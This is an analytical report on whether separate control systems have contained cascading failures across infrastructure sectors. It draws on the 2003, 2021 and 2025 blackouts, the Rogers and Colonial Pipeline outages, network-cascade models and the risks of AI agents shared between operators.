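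ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power (the part of the power flow that supports voltage but does no useful work), rapid drops in output and generators disconnecting. As the voltage rose, protection systems disconnected plants, which pushed the voltage higher still.

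Portugal has its own grid company and control room, but the failure still spread there from Spain because the two countries' grids form one electrical system. For France, TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* mentions only short disturbances in a small area of the south-west. So premise 1 fails here for operators, even without considering other sectors.

The blackout then reached other sectors within minutes or hours. Trains stopped across Spain, and the Spanish government said about 35,000 passengers needed help. The Madrid metro shut down and traffic lights went dark. Mobile networks ran on batteries at first, then lost more and more masts during the afternoon. Many shops could take only cash because card terminals had neither power nor a connection. These were propagated failures by the test of the severed link, because there is no reason to think the trains or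 masts would have stopped if their power had stayed on.

Hospitals kept their essential services running on generators. Banks could not serve many of their customers, but there were no reports that the blackout had corrupted accounts or that wrong voltage settings had disturbed payment software. When the power returned, most other services could restart without repairs, although the railways needed longer. The grid took until 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain to recover, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest.

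The official investigation doesn't establish how far the damage spread beyond electricity. Its panel consisted of grid operators, regional coordination centres and energy regulators, and its recommendations are about the power system. Inquiries tend to stay within one sector even when a failure spreads to others, so there is usually less evidence about how it spread than about the initial failure.

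#### The Rogers outage

Rogers is one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies. Early on 8 July 2022, its engineers were in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading the network's core, which carries all traffic. They removed a filter from the settings of some routers. Without it, a flood of routing information overwhelmed the core routers, which crashed within minutes.

Mobile and fixed-line services both went down because they shared that core. The consultancy Xona Partners, which investigated the outage for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that engineers also relied on the failed network to access the equipment. They needed about 14 hours to identify the cause. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high-risk, but its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to "low" after the earlier phases went well.

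The outage spread to the payments sector because Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network, relied on Rogers for its connections. Debit payments and electronic transfers failed across the country, even for customers of other phone companies. Credit cards still worked in shops that had another internet provider. Some callers could not reach emergency services because Rogers' radio masts were still on, so their phones stayed attached to its network instead of switching to another.

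Transport had milder problems. Toronto could no longer remotely adjust the timing of about a quarter of its traffic signals, but the signals kept working. Commuter trains ran, although passengers had trouble paying. The outage caused no major power cut, and the networks of Rogers's main competitors, Bell and Telus, stayed up.

This failure closely fits the Dutch pattern. It began in telecommunications, spread one step into finance, emergency services and transport, and then stopped. The number of steps is a poor measure of the damage, since a single step was enough to disable a national payment network.

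#### The Texas failures

Electricity and gas failed together in Texas in February 2021, when extreme cold froze equipment at power stations and gas wells. A joint inquiry by NERC and FERC, the US federal energy regulator, found that 1,045 generating units in Texas and the surrounding region had outages, ran at reduced output or failed to start. Freezing caused about 44% of these problems, and trouble with fuel supply, mostly gas, caused about 31%.

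Early on 15 February, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, began ordering power cuts because the remaining plants could not meet demand. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts. The grid's frequency had dropped so far that many more generators could have disconnected if it had stayed there for about four and a half minutes longer, and the entire grid might have collapsed.

The power cuts then made the gas shortage worse. Gas wells, compressors and processing plants often run on electricity, and most weren't on the lists of critical customers that grid companies spare from cuts. Texas gas production fell by almost half, from 21.3 billion cubic feet a day to 11.8 billion on the worst day, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The inquiry attributed about a fifth of the region's lost production to loss of power, from ordered cuts or damaged lines, and more than two-fifths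 to the cold itself.

This was an interdependency, which Luiijf and colleagues rarely found in their news reports. But the cold did more of the damage than the loop between the two sectors. Some wells would have kept running if they had not depended on electricity, though many others would still have frozen.

Water supplies were also disrupted, both because pumping stations and treatment plants lost power and because pipes froze and burst. More than 14 million people had their supply disrupted or had to boil their water. Telephone and card services failed in places without electricity, but the national telephone and payment networks kept running. The neighbouring grids also had to cut customers off, though for much shorter periods.

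Some of the financial harm outlasted the cold. Wholesale electricity prices stayed at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for days, and Brazos Electric Power Cooperative, which supplied power to local cooperatives across Texas, filed for bankruptcy on 1 March. The harm spread through prices, a logical dependency that separate control systems could not have prevented.

### A version of premise 1 that fits the record

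Premise 1's claim that failures mostly stayed within one sector holds up. About four in five of the European failures that began on their own had no reported effect on any other service, and the share would probably be higher if small failures were included. The claim about operators is much weaker, because an operator that shares a grid or a network core with others can lose service through no fault of its own, as Portugal's did.

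The large events fit the premise worst, since all three crossed into several sectors. A version that fits the evidence would be:

*Most recorded failures did not spread to another sector. A substantial minority did, usually from energy or telecommunications and within two or three steps, and some of the largest failures reached many sectors at once.*

In the three large cases, what mainly spread between sectors was the loss of a needed service, such as electricity, gas or a data connection. Interac lost its connection to Rogers and the Spanish railways lost power, but neither received and carried out a faulty instruction from the other sector's systems. The faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024 caused the same software error in several sectors, but it came from a common supplier rather than passing from one infrastructure operator's control system to another's.

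The reworded premise still supports a narrower version of the separation argument, in which wrong commands and settings seem to have stayed with the operator that made them, at least in these three cases. The effects of failures often spread to other sectors, so the argument can't claim that separate control systems contained those effects. Premise 2 covers whether separation kept the commands and settings from spreading.

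## What stopped past failures from spreading

Under premise 2, separate control systems contained past failures, but other things could have stopped them. An investigator can test the premise by reversing the severed-link test, imagining that two operators' control systems had been joined just before a failure and asking whether the failure would have spread further. If it would have stopped in the same place, separation was not what contained it.

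A barrier can also be credited with containing a failure only if the failure reached it. If no faulty command reached the edge of the grid company's network, the lack of a connection to the bank did not contain that failure, though it might contain a different one.

### The rival explanations

Electricity grids have automatic barriers that work the same way whoever runs the control room. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line or at a generator and opens a circuit breaker when the readings suggest a fault. If enough lines open, part of the grid becomes an electrical island, which can keep running if its power stations match its demand. Automatic load-shedding helps by disconnecting some customers when there isn't enough generation for everyone.

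Stocks and batteries give people time to fix a failure before it spreads. A four-hour battery at a mobile mast keeps shorter power cuts from reaching the phone network but only delays the effect of longer ones. Suppose power cuts last two hours on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution. The share that outlasts a battery of $T$ hours is then $e^{-T/2}$, so 14% of power cuts would outlast a four-hour battery and 2% an eight-hour one. (Real power cuts probably include more very long ones than this formula predicts.) A backup generator does the same for as long as its fuel lasts, if it starts. As the flood in Rome showed, two backups in one building may give little more protection than one.

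Manual operation keeps a service going without its control computers, for example when staff open valves by hand and read gauges on site. It needs enough people who know how to do it, and a process slow enough for them to follow. Differences in equipment reduce failures from shared causes, since a flaw in one maker's router may not affect another's. Finally, people improvise when their procedures don't cover what is happening.

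| Explanation | Evidence that it did the containing |
|---|---|
| Separate control systems | A faulty command or program got to the edge of one operator's system and had no way into the next |
| Relays and islands | The outage ended at lines that relays had opened, and the areas beyond kept their power |
| Stocks and batteries | Sites with larger stores kept working longer in the same outage |
| Backup generators | Sites with generators kept working while similar sites without them stopped |
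| Manual operation | The service continued with the control computers off |
| Different equipment | A fault disabled one make while other makes in the same conditions kept working |
| Improvisation | Staff departed from procedure, and following it would have let the failure spread |

Several of the things that stop a failure from spreading often act at once. When Rogers's network failed in 2022, its competitors Bell and Telus stayed up. They had separate networks, control systems and settings, so we can't tell from the outage alone which of these differences protected them.

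### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio.

FirstEnergy's computers began failing at 14:14, and its control room lost its main alarm and monitoring systems. The company had no backup monitoring tools and no procedure to ensure that operators knew whether their tools were working. At 15:05 the regional grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible faults. Over the next hour three of FirstEnergy's main lines failed, all because the company had let trees grow too close to them, and smaller lines began to fail too. FirstEnergy might have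 prevented the whole blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line went out at 16:05:57, but its operators didn't know they needed to act.

Other organisations couldn't see the problem clearly either. MISO, which coordinated the grid in FirstEnergy's region, monitored some lines with out-of-date readings. Its monitoring software also lacked live data from another utility's line, which kept MISO from noticing FirstEnergy's trouble sooner. MISO and the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, had no joint procedure for handling a problem that one noticed in the other's area. FirstEnergy didn't properly warn its neighbours, and it hadn't signed the agreement that would have given MISO authority over it.

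Separation therefore did harm mainly by limiting what each organisation knew. Sharing information doesn't require sharing control, since MISO could have received every reading from Ohio without being able to open a circuit breaker there. Separation may also have kept the alarm failure from spreading. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force lists no neighbour whose alarms failed because FirstEnergy's had. If the companies had run a joint alarm system, the same computer failure might have left all of them without alarms.

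#### Where the blackout stopped

Separate control rooms did not stop the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 from spreading. At 16:10:38.6, northern Ohio lost its last main line to Pennsylvania, and power surged towards Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit by a longer route through New York and Ontario. Less than seven seconds later, the north-east had split from the rest of the eastern grid without any action by operators. The cascade was essentially over by 16:13.

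The relays on these lines track the ratio of voltage to current, known as the apparent impedance:

$$Z = \frac{V}{I}.$$

A relay opens the line when $Z$ falls below a set value, at once or after a delay. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, but so does a large surge. If the voltage drops by a fifth and the current doubles, $Z$ falls to 40% of its earlier value, and the relay may disconnect a line that has no fault.

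Relays on long lines react to a wider range of readings, so long lines tended to trip first. Two of them, 177 and 207 miles long, linked Pennsylvania to New York, and losing them partly shielded Pennsylvania from the surge. The lines between Ontario and Michigan were only about two miles long and tripped less easily, so some kept carrying power for more than a minute.

In three places, the edge of the blackout ran through the area of a single grid coordinator, which shows how little control rooms had to do with where it stopped. PJM coordinated the grid across New Jersey, but the north-east of the state lost power with New York City while the rest stayed connected to the surviving grid. South-west Connecticut lost power while most of New England kept it. Much of western New York survived as an island with about 5,700 megawatts of demand, and engineers used it to begin restoring both New York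 and Ontario.

Québec's grid boundary did match an operator's boundary, but for an electrical reason. The grid connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which largely block swings in frequency. The drawback is that these links can't provide instant help when a neighbour loses a power station.

An island kept its power only if its supply and demand were close. New England had been exporting power and kept running, with help from operators who cut off about 500 megawatts by hand. Eastern New York had been importing. Automatic load-shedding disconnected 7,115 megawatts there, but most of the island still lost power. This was partly because power stations across the region had shut down to protect their equipment, some of them unnecessarily, and many had settings that didn't fit the load-shedding scheme.

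Relays also helped the failure grow. One opened that last line from Ohio to Pennsylvania, which released the surge. An earlier blackout in 1965, which affected 30 million people, began when a backup relay opened one of five lines from a power station in Ontario. The other four went out within 2.5 seconds.

Deliberate islanding did little to contain the 2003 blackout. The investigators simulated schemes to split the grid before the surge arrived and concluded that these would have been ineffective, because no event that day could have triggered a split in time and the split itself could have caused damaging swings. Their simulation matched the recorded data very closely until 16:10:40, about five seconds before the north-east separated, so the relay records are better evidence of where the blackout stopped.

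There is less evidence on backup power. Some power stations ran their own pumps and cooling from generators on site, while others relied on the grid and shut down when its voltage became unstable. Comparing the two groups could show what backup generators achieved. However, for 40% of the generating units that went offline during or after the cascade, the investigators received no useful information about the cause.

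### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel that the US East Coast uses. A criminal attack led to its shutdown, and the outage spread further than the malicious software apparently did. The company had separate networks for its business computers and the equipment that ran the pipeline, so the case is a test of whether separating networks within one operator contains a failure.

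Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a business system. A control-centre supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, testified that the company wanted to keep the malicious software out of the control network and didn't know whether it was already there (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). He said at a Senate hearing that even a 1% chance of infection there justified the shutdown (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). A month after the attack, investigators had found no evidence that the control network had been infected.

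So separate control equipment didn't keep the fuel flowing. The outage spread from the business computers to the pipeline through a human decision, a logical dependency in Petit and Lewis's sense. Separation keeps a service running only if staff can tell quickly that it has held. The pipeline also needed some of the business systems. Blount told the senators that Colonial had to restore the critical ones before restarting safely, so even a perfect barrier between the networks might not have prevented a stoppage.

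It isn't clear that separation stopped the malicious software either. Blount credited the company's quick response, but as chief executive he had an interest in defending a costly shutdown. He also told the senators that the attackers, DarkSide, don't typically go after control networks. If the attack never targeted the control network, neither the separation nor the shutdown stopped the software from spreading there.

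Manual operation helped a little. Colonial ran some local lines by hand within hours, and employees read gauges along the route. But its managers judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole system manually. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that many of the people who once ran such systems by hand had retired or were about to. A company can gradually lose this fallback as those workers leave, without anyone deciding to remove it.

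Fuel already in storage gave customers some time, though panic buying used it up faster. According to Senator Josh Hawley, nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out. Regulators let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel, which replaced some of the missing supply. The pipeline began to return to service on the evening of 12 May. A longer stoppage would have put more strain on the stocks at airports and ambulance services, Blount's main worry on the first day.

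### Improvisation in California and the Netherlands

The best evidence for improvisation comes from de Bruijne and van Eeten's *Systems that Should Have Failed*, which draws on more than 130 interviews and extensive observation in control rooms. The paper concentrates on California's grid operator and the Dutch mobile company KPN Mobile, both in industries that privatisation and deregulation had divided among many competing companies.

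During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, operating reserves fell to 1.5% on 125 days, but rolling blackouts occurred on only eight days, for 27 hours in total. The electricity not delivered during the blackouts would have supplied the state's homes for an hour at most. The number of KPN Mobile customers increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2001, while the number of incidents that affected them rose by half.

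De Bruijne and van Eeten attribute this record largely to control-room staff who relied on experience, experimented on the live system and made informal deals with other organisations. This nearly reverses premise 2, because the companies were separate and their staff prevented failures by cooperating across companies.

However, de Bruijne and van Eeten mention that the organisations gradually redefined their standards of reliability, so they may have succeeded partly because the standards became easier to meet. Overloads on California's transmission lines showed that the grid was running closer to failure than before. We also can't tell how often improvisation fails by looking at two organisations that coped. In Ohio in 2003, people made many phone calls during the hour before the cascade, but FirstEnergy still didn't cut demand. Informal contact is less useful when nobody has a reliable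 picture of what is going wrong.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Two well-known theories predicted that dividing these industries would make them less reliable. The first is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, though such accidents may be rare. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways the designers didn't foresee. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, so a failure in one part quickly affects others and staff can't easily isolate it or work around it. The second, high-reliability theory, comes from studies of organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents.

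Perrow's account gives premise 2 some support. Separate control systems prevent some unexpected interactions and make a failed part easier to isolate. But coupling also depends on how fast a failure spreads and how much supply is stored. The 2003 power surge crossed several states in seconds, too fast for control room staff to respond, whether or not their systems were connected. Fuel moves slowly and is stored in tanks, so people had days to respond to the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

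Perrow also argued that safety devices can make accidents more likely by adding complexity. In the 2003 blackout, for example, the surge triggered a protection scheme in Canada's Maritime provinces that was meant to respond if their main link to New England failed. The link was intact, but the scheme disconnected 380 megawatts of generation when the region was about to need all the power it could get.

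In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) applies the theory to AI agents. Companies want to put agents into systems that are already complex, where the agents could act unpredictably and at high speed. Jackson concludes that we should expect "normal AI accidents" as a permanent risk. This is plausible, but the theory doesn't estimate how often such accidents would happen, and an inevitable accident could still stay inside one company. De Bruijne and van Eeten think both theories need changes, because the organisations they studied stayed reliable in conditions where both theories predicted that reliability would decline.

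### Separation before AI agents

Operators had given up much of their isolation before AI agents existed. Utilities, for example, began connecting to the internet in the 1990s. Colonial Pipeline's attackers got in through an old remote-access account that the company no longer meant to use and that its security tests had missed. The account had a complicated password but no multi-factor authentication. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread between computers with the same Windows flaw, disrupting Britain's National Health Service, the Spanish telephone company Telefónica and the German railways.

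Control Global's *ACTUAL domestic and international ICS cyber incidents from common causes* (2015), a blog post by Joe Weiss, argues that a problem in one industry can affect others because only a few companies make industrial control and network equipment. Weiss, who had collected almost 400 incidents, describes a network device that failed at a power station outside the United States and flooded the network with traffic. The control system lost its programmed instructions while two generating units were running. In a similar event, an American power station lost more than 1,100 megawatts without warning. Network devices also disrupted a chemical plant and, in at least one case, stopped all the trains on a mass transit system.

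The two power stations had bought their control systems and network devices from different companies, so these examples don't quite support the point about suppliers. They are better evidence that different makes can share a weakness, which makes differences in equipment a less reliable barrier. The sites also didn't fail together, and readers can't check the details because Control Global doesn't name them.

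This erosion casts some doubt on premise 2, because if failures kept stopping early while connections multiplied, something other than separation was probably stopping them. But most of the new connections joined a company's control equipment to its own offices, its suppliers or the internet. They rarely let a grid company's control room send commands to a bank or a railway, so the separation between sectors has probably eroded less than the separation within companies. Testing this would require following operators over time and comparing how isolated they were with how often their failures spread. The Dutch incident database didn't record how isolated each operator's control system was.

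### What is left of premise 2

Premise 2 is most plausible for faulty commands, settings and software. FirstEnergy's computer failure stayed at FirstEnergy, but a joint system could have carried it to other companies. The evidence for this is still limited, because investigators have few records of a faulty command reaching the edge of one operator's control system and stopping there. Harmful software could also cross between organisations wherever their ordinary computers were connected, as WannaCry did.

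When services such as electricity or fuel failed in the past, relays, electrical boundaries, spare capacity, stockpiles and people mostly did more to limit the damage than poor exchange of information did. In Ohio, poor exchange of information made the damage worse.

An AI agent shared between sectors could weaken those defences if it could change them, for example by adjusting a relay or drawing down a reserve. A relay can protect a line whatever caused the overload, but only if its setting suits how the grid is running. In 1965, the staff responsible for the first line to fail didn't know how its relay was set.

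## When linking two networks makes failures larger and when smaller

Premise 5 is that new paths between sectors make large failures more likely. The evidence from network models is mixed. In these models, researchers represent each infrastructure as nodes joined by links, remove some nodes and calculate how much still works. Linking two networks does harm in some models but not in others, mainly because the models are built on different assumptions about what a link does.

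### Networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled an extreme form of dependence, using the example of a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each power station needs one particular server for control, and that server needs the same station for electricity, so if either fails, the other fails at once. A station or server also stops working if it is cut off from the main body of its own network.

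A failure then unfolds in rounds.

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their servers fail with them.
2. The grid breaks into fragments. Stations outside the largest fragment stop working, and so do their servers.
3. The communications network has different links, so it breaks in different places. Servers outside its largest fragment stop, along with their power stations.
4. These losses fragment the grid further, and the rounds continue until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left.

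The main result is for random networks, in which any two nodes are equally likely to have a link. Let $k$ be the average number of links per node, $s$ the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and $M$ the share that still works at the end. In a very large single network, a node works if it survived and has at least one link to the main body, which gives

$$M = s\,(1 - e^{-kM}).$$

In an interdependent pair, a node needs such a link in both networks. If both have the same $k$, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

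$$M = s\,(1 - e^{-kM})^2.$$

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When $M$ is small, the bracket is roughly $kM$. The equation for the single network becomes $M \approx skM$, so a main body, however small, can survive as long as $s$ is above $1/k$. For the pair, the right-hand side is roughly $sk^2M^2$, which is much less than $M$ when $M$ is small, so a small main body can't sustain itself. When $s$ falls below about $2.46/k$, the pair therefore goes from a substantial working part to none.

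With four links per node, the thresholds are 25% for the single network and 61% for the pair. Solving the two equations shows that the single network and the pair behave differently as they break down.

| Nodes left after the initial failure | Still working in a single network | Still working in an interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
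| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The collapse would also be hard to anticipate. With 60% of nodes left, it takes about 15 rounds. The share of nodes still working drops to about 36% in the first four rounds. It then falls by only one or two percentage points a round for a while, as if the damage were about to stop, before dropping sharply to zero. Recorded cascades between real infrastructures, though, seldom went beyond two or three steps.

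Highly connected nodes, or hubs, hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs lose this advantage in a pair of interdependent networks, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

Backup power weakens all these effects. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version of the model in which only some nodes depend on the other network, for instance because some servers have emergency generators. In its examples, which use random networks with 2.5 links per node, a single network fails when fewer than 40% of its nodes are left, and a fully interdependent pair fails when fewer than 98% are. When 70% of the nodes in one network and 60% in the other are dependent, the pair still collapses abruptly, but only when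 fewer than about 75% of nodes are left. When 20% and 75% are dependent, the threshold is about 60% and the decline is gradual.

### The Italian blackout of September 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues used the blackout of 28 September 2003 in Italy as their real-world example. It affected more than 56 million people and trapped 30,000 on trains, according to Johnson, an accident researcher at the University of Glasgow. According to the *Nature* paper, power stations shut down and caused communications nodes to fail, which shut down more power stations.

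UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry by the association of grid operators in continental Europe, gives a different account. At 03:01, a heavily loaded Swiss line shut down after electricity jumped from it to a tree. A second Swiss line took on much of its load, which it could carry safely for only about 15 minutes. That line failed at 03:25, also because of a tree. The remaining lines into Italy were overloaded and disconnected automatically, cutting Italy off from the rest of the European grid about 12 seconds after the second line failed.

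Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity. Automatic systems disconnected about 10,900 megawatts of demand to make up for the lost imports, but Italian generators supplying about 7,500 megawatts also shut down, and the country was still about 1,900 megawatts short. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. UCTE lists why 62 thermal generating units shut down. Half did so because relays reacted to the low frequency, and loss of communications isn't listed as a reason for any of them.

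The communication failure before the collapse was between people. Staff at the Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, didn't know about the 15-minute limit and didn't phone the Italian control room until 03:11. They asked Italy to reduce its imports by 300 megawatts, which wasn't enough. UCTE concluded that the right response was to switch off the pumps filling Italy's storage reservoirs, which were using about 3,500 megawatts. ETRANS also never sent the emergency fax that Switzerland, France and Italy had agreed on after a similar incident in 2000.

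Telecommunications equipment did fail later, while engineers were restoring power. At 06:31 the control centre in Rome lost all its data from the areas around Florence and northern Rome because a telecommunications network was down. At 08:50 it lost the data from Naples and Palermo too. The data from some areas didn't return until 13:17. UCTE thought that the first loss had little effect on how long restoration took, but that the second made it harder to coordinate work in the centre and south. The last customers got their power back more than 18 hours after the collapse.

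So there was some feedback from communications to electricity, but it prolonged the blackout rather than causing it. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), the source that Buldyrev and colleagues cite, also fits this account. It describes how the blackout degraded communications, which then affected the grid's SCADA network. Its simulation covers only one direction, from faults on the Italian grid to the internet network that Italian researchers use.

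The *Nature* paper's map of the failure spreading back and forth across Italy illustrates the model and doesn't reconstruct the event. It uses the real locations of power stations and servers but assumes that each server depends on the nearest station. Havlin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the *Nature* paper, call it a "cartoon of a typical cascade". The mathematics doesn't depend on the Italian case, but the case is poor evidence that real networks behave like the model.

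### Links that share load

A link can also let one network help another. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with a "sandpile" model, in which grains of sand stand for load. Grains are dropped on nodes at random. When a node holds more grains than it can take, it passes one to each neighbour, which may then overflow too. Nodes that overflow keep working, unlike the failed nodes in Buldyrev's model.

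Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network, and some also had a link to the other network. They counted a cascade as large if it made more than half of a network's nodes overflow. When the share of nodes with an outside link rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, large cascades in each network became about 70% less likely, because the other network absorbed load that would otherwise have kept circulating. Beyond 7.5%, large cascades became more likely again, because each network received more of the other's overload and got back more of the load it had passed on.

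The number of connecting links that is best for one network isn't best for the pair. Each added link made the largest cascades across both networks somewhat bigger and small cascades within each network more common. The best number can also differ between the two networks. When one had three internal links per node and the other had four, the weaker network did best when about 5% of its nodes had outside links, and the stronger one did best at about 30%.

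The largest cascades grew mostly because the added links let the system hold more load, rather than because they connected the two networks. In the model, a node's capacity equals its number of links, so each new link makes room for more sand, which builds up until it fills much of that room. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with links between the networks, instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades hardly grew.

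Europe's grid has developed in a similar way. UCTE notes that engineers connected national grids so that they could help each other in emergencies, but that growing trade had pushed the system closer to its limits. In May 1993, most of Italy's grid separated from its neighbours and was short of 4,100 megawatts, but automatic disconnections stabilised it. When Italy's grid separated again in 2003, the initial shortfall was more than 6,600 megawatts, and automatic disconnections did not stabilise it. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two events differed in other ways.

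Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that sand doesn't flow like electricity. Their model also assumes a system on the edge of runaway failure, with an $R$ of exactly 1 in the branching model's terms, while the records of power lines and of European infrastructure both gave about 0.3. They defend the assumption by noting that real blackouts, like cascades in the sandpile, are usually small but occasionally enormous. Even so, the 7.5% figure describes the simulated networks, and a grid company can't use it to decide how many connections to build.

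### Links that carry control

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues tested the pessimistic model against more realistic ones in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014). They used data on the Polish transmission grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, to calculate how power would flow through it. When a line fails, its power moves to other routes and may overload lines hundreds of miles away, whereas in simpler contagion models a failure spreads only to neighbouring nodes.

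They then added a communications network with nearly the same layout as the grid. Once a minute, a control centre collects readings from every node it can reach and works out the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines. Buldyrev's model leaves out this benefit of linking the networks because its links can only pass on failures.

Korkali and colleagues tried three versions of the link.

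- **Ideal:** communications nodes have reliable batteries and keep working through a power cut.
- **Non-ideal:** a communications node may fail when its area loses power. If half the local demand is cut off, for instance, the node has a 50% chance of failing. The control centre can no longer see or control that part of the grid, but the electrical equipment keeps running.
- **Vulnerable:** when a communications node fails, the generators and customers at the matching grid node are cut off immediately.

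Each test removed nodes at random, 5% of them in the main comparison, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the ideal and non-ideal versions, the grid became steadily more robust as more of its nodes were linked to the communications network, and it was most robust when all of them were. In the vulnerable version, every increase in coupling made the grid less robust, though only slightly on one of the measures. Buldyrev's model, applied to the same grid, also gave the best result with no coupling. The non-ideal links still helped when Korkali and colleagues replaced the Polish layout with four artificial ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on the Polish layout.

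The Polish data also show a problem with applying Buldyrev's formula directly to power grids. The grid averages 2.42 links per node, which puts the threshold of $2.46/k$ slightly above 100%. A random interdependent pair with that average couldn't work even with every node intact. Real grids and their communications networks do work, so they can't be both randomly laid out and completely dependent on each other.

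Adding the physics of electricity to a model doesn't always make a grid look safer. Without any communications network, the Polish grid was much more vulnerable in the power-flow model than in a simple contagion model. Seth Blumsack, an engineer who compared other models on part of a real grid, reached the opposite conclusion. He told the science magazine Scienceline that bringing down the system is "a lot harder" than network-only methods suggest. Gerald Paul, one of Buldyrev's co-authors, defended these methods in the magazine as a way to measure how well a grid withstands the loss of nodes.

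The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains the disagreement over coupling. Coupling helps if a power station can keep running after its control unit fails, and does harm if it can't.

| Model | What a link does | What happens when the other end fails | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev | Supplies something essential | The node stops at once | Sudden collapse after a smaller initial failure |
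| Brummitt | Passes on excess load | The node receives more load | Fewer large cascades in each network up to a point, but larger ones across the pair |
| Korkali, ideal and non-ideal | Carries readings and commands | The equipment runs without remote control | Smaller blackouts |
| Korkali, vulnerable | Carries readings and commands | The equipment stops at once | Larger blackouts |

### What kind of link an AI agent would make

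An AI agent would fit Buldyrev's model only if the agent and the equipment couldn't run without each other. For example, a substation might shut down whenever the agent stopped responding, while the agent ran on servers powered only by that substation. A fallback at the substation or a generator at the data centre would break the loop, at least for a time. The links would probably differ too, because Buldyrev's model pairs each power station with its own server, whereas one AI service might support hundreds of sites. If that service failed, it would affect them all at once, which is closer to a shared cause than to failures spreading over many rounds.

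Brummitt's model applies better to an agent that moves work between systems. For example, a logistics agent might switch freight from a blocked railway to lorries. Lorry companies could absorb the freight from a minor blockage, but a national rail stoppage might overwhelm them. The danger would grow if both industries kept less spare capacity because they relied on the agent to find it elsewhere.

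The ideal and non-ideal versions of Korkali's model apply to an agent that watches several systems and relieves overloads, when the equipment can keep running without it. The agent would need enough time to act. The model's control centre acts once a minute, so a similar agent could have helped during the 24 minutes between the two line failures in Switzerland, but not in the 12 seconds that followed. After the blackout, ETRANS and the Italian grid operator began to exchange more live data, so they too responded to a cross-border failure by adding links.

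Unlike an AI agent, the simulated control centre never makes a mistake with the information it has. It can only reduce demand or generation, and it always finds the best cuts for the nodes it can reach. Buldyrev's and Brummitt's models don't include wrong commands either, so all three models leave out the danger central to the separation argument, that an agent can be working normally and still do the wrong thing.

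As a rough illustration, suppose a grid has ten disturbances a year, and an agent cuts the share that become large blackouts from 10% to 4%. It then prevents 0.6 large blackouts a year. If the agent also takes 10,000 actions a year when nothing is wrong, and one in about 17,000 of those causes a large blackout, it causes about as many large blackouts as it prevents.

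## How likely sectors are to fail together if they use the same AI model

The network models describe failures that spread along links. A shared AI model could make two operators fail together even without a link between them, which would add to $C$ rather than $p$ in the expression $Np + C$. The increase would depend on what the operators share, because "the same AI" can mean several things.

### What operators can share

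A grid company and a railway might share one running agent that has accounts at both. If the agent crashed, both would lose it at once, and a wrong instruction could cause errors at both companies. They might instead run separate copies of one vendor's product, such as a maintenance assistant. A bad update could then break both copies on the same day, and a security flaw in one copy would also exist in the other.

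Competing vendors may also build on the same foundation model. Their products could then give the same wrong answer to the same question, and a trick that works on one product might work on the other. Alternatively, the operators might use unrelated models that run on the same cloud host, so an outage at the host would stop both services.

| What the operators share | Most likely joint failure | When it would strike |
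|---|---|---|
| One running agent | The agent stops, or follows the same wrong instruction everywhere | Within minutes |
| One vendor's product | A bad update, or a security flaw in every copy | Within hours of the update, or whenever someone attacks |
| One foundation model | The same wrong answer | Only when the operators ask similar questions |
| One cloud host | The service stops | At once |

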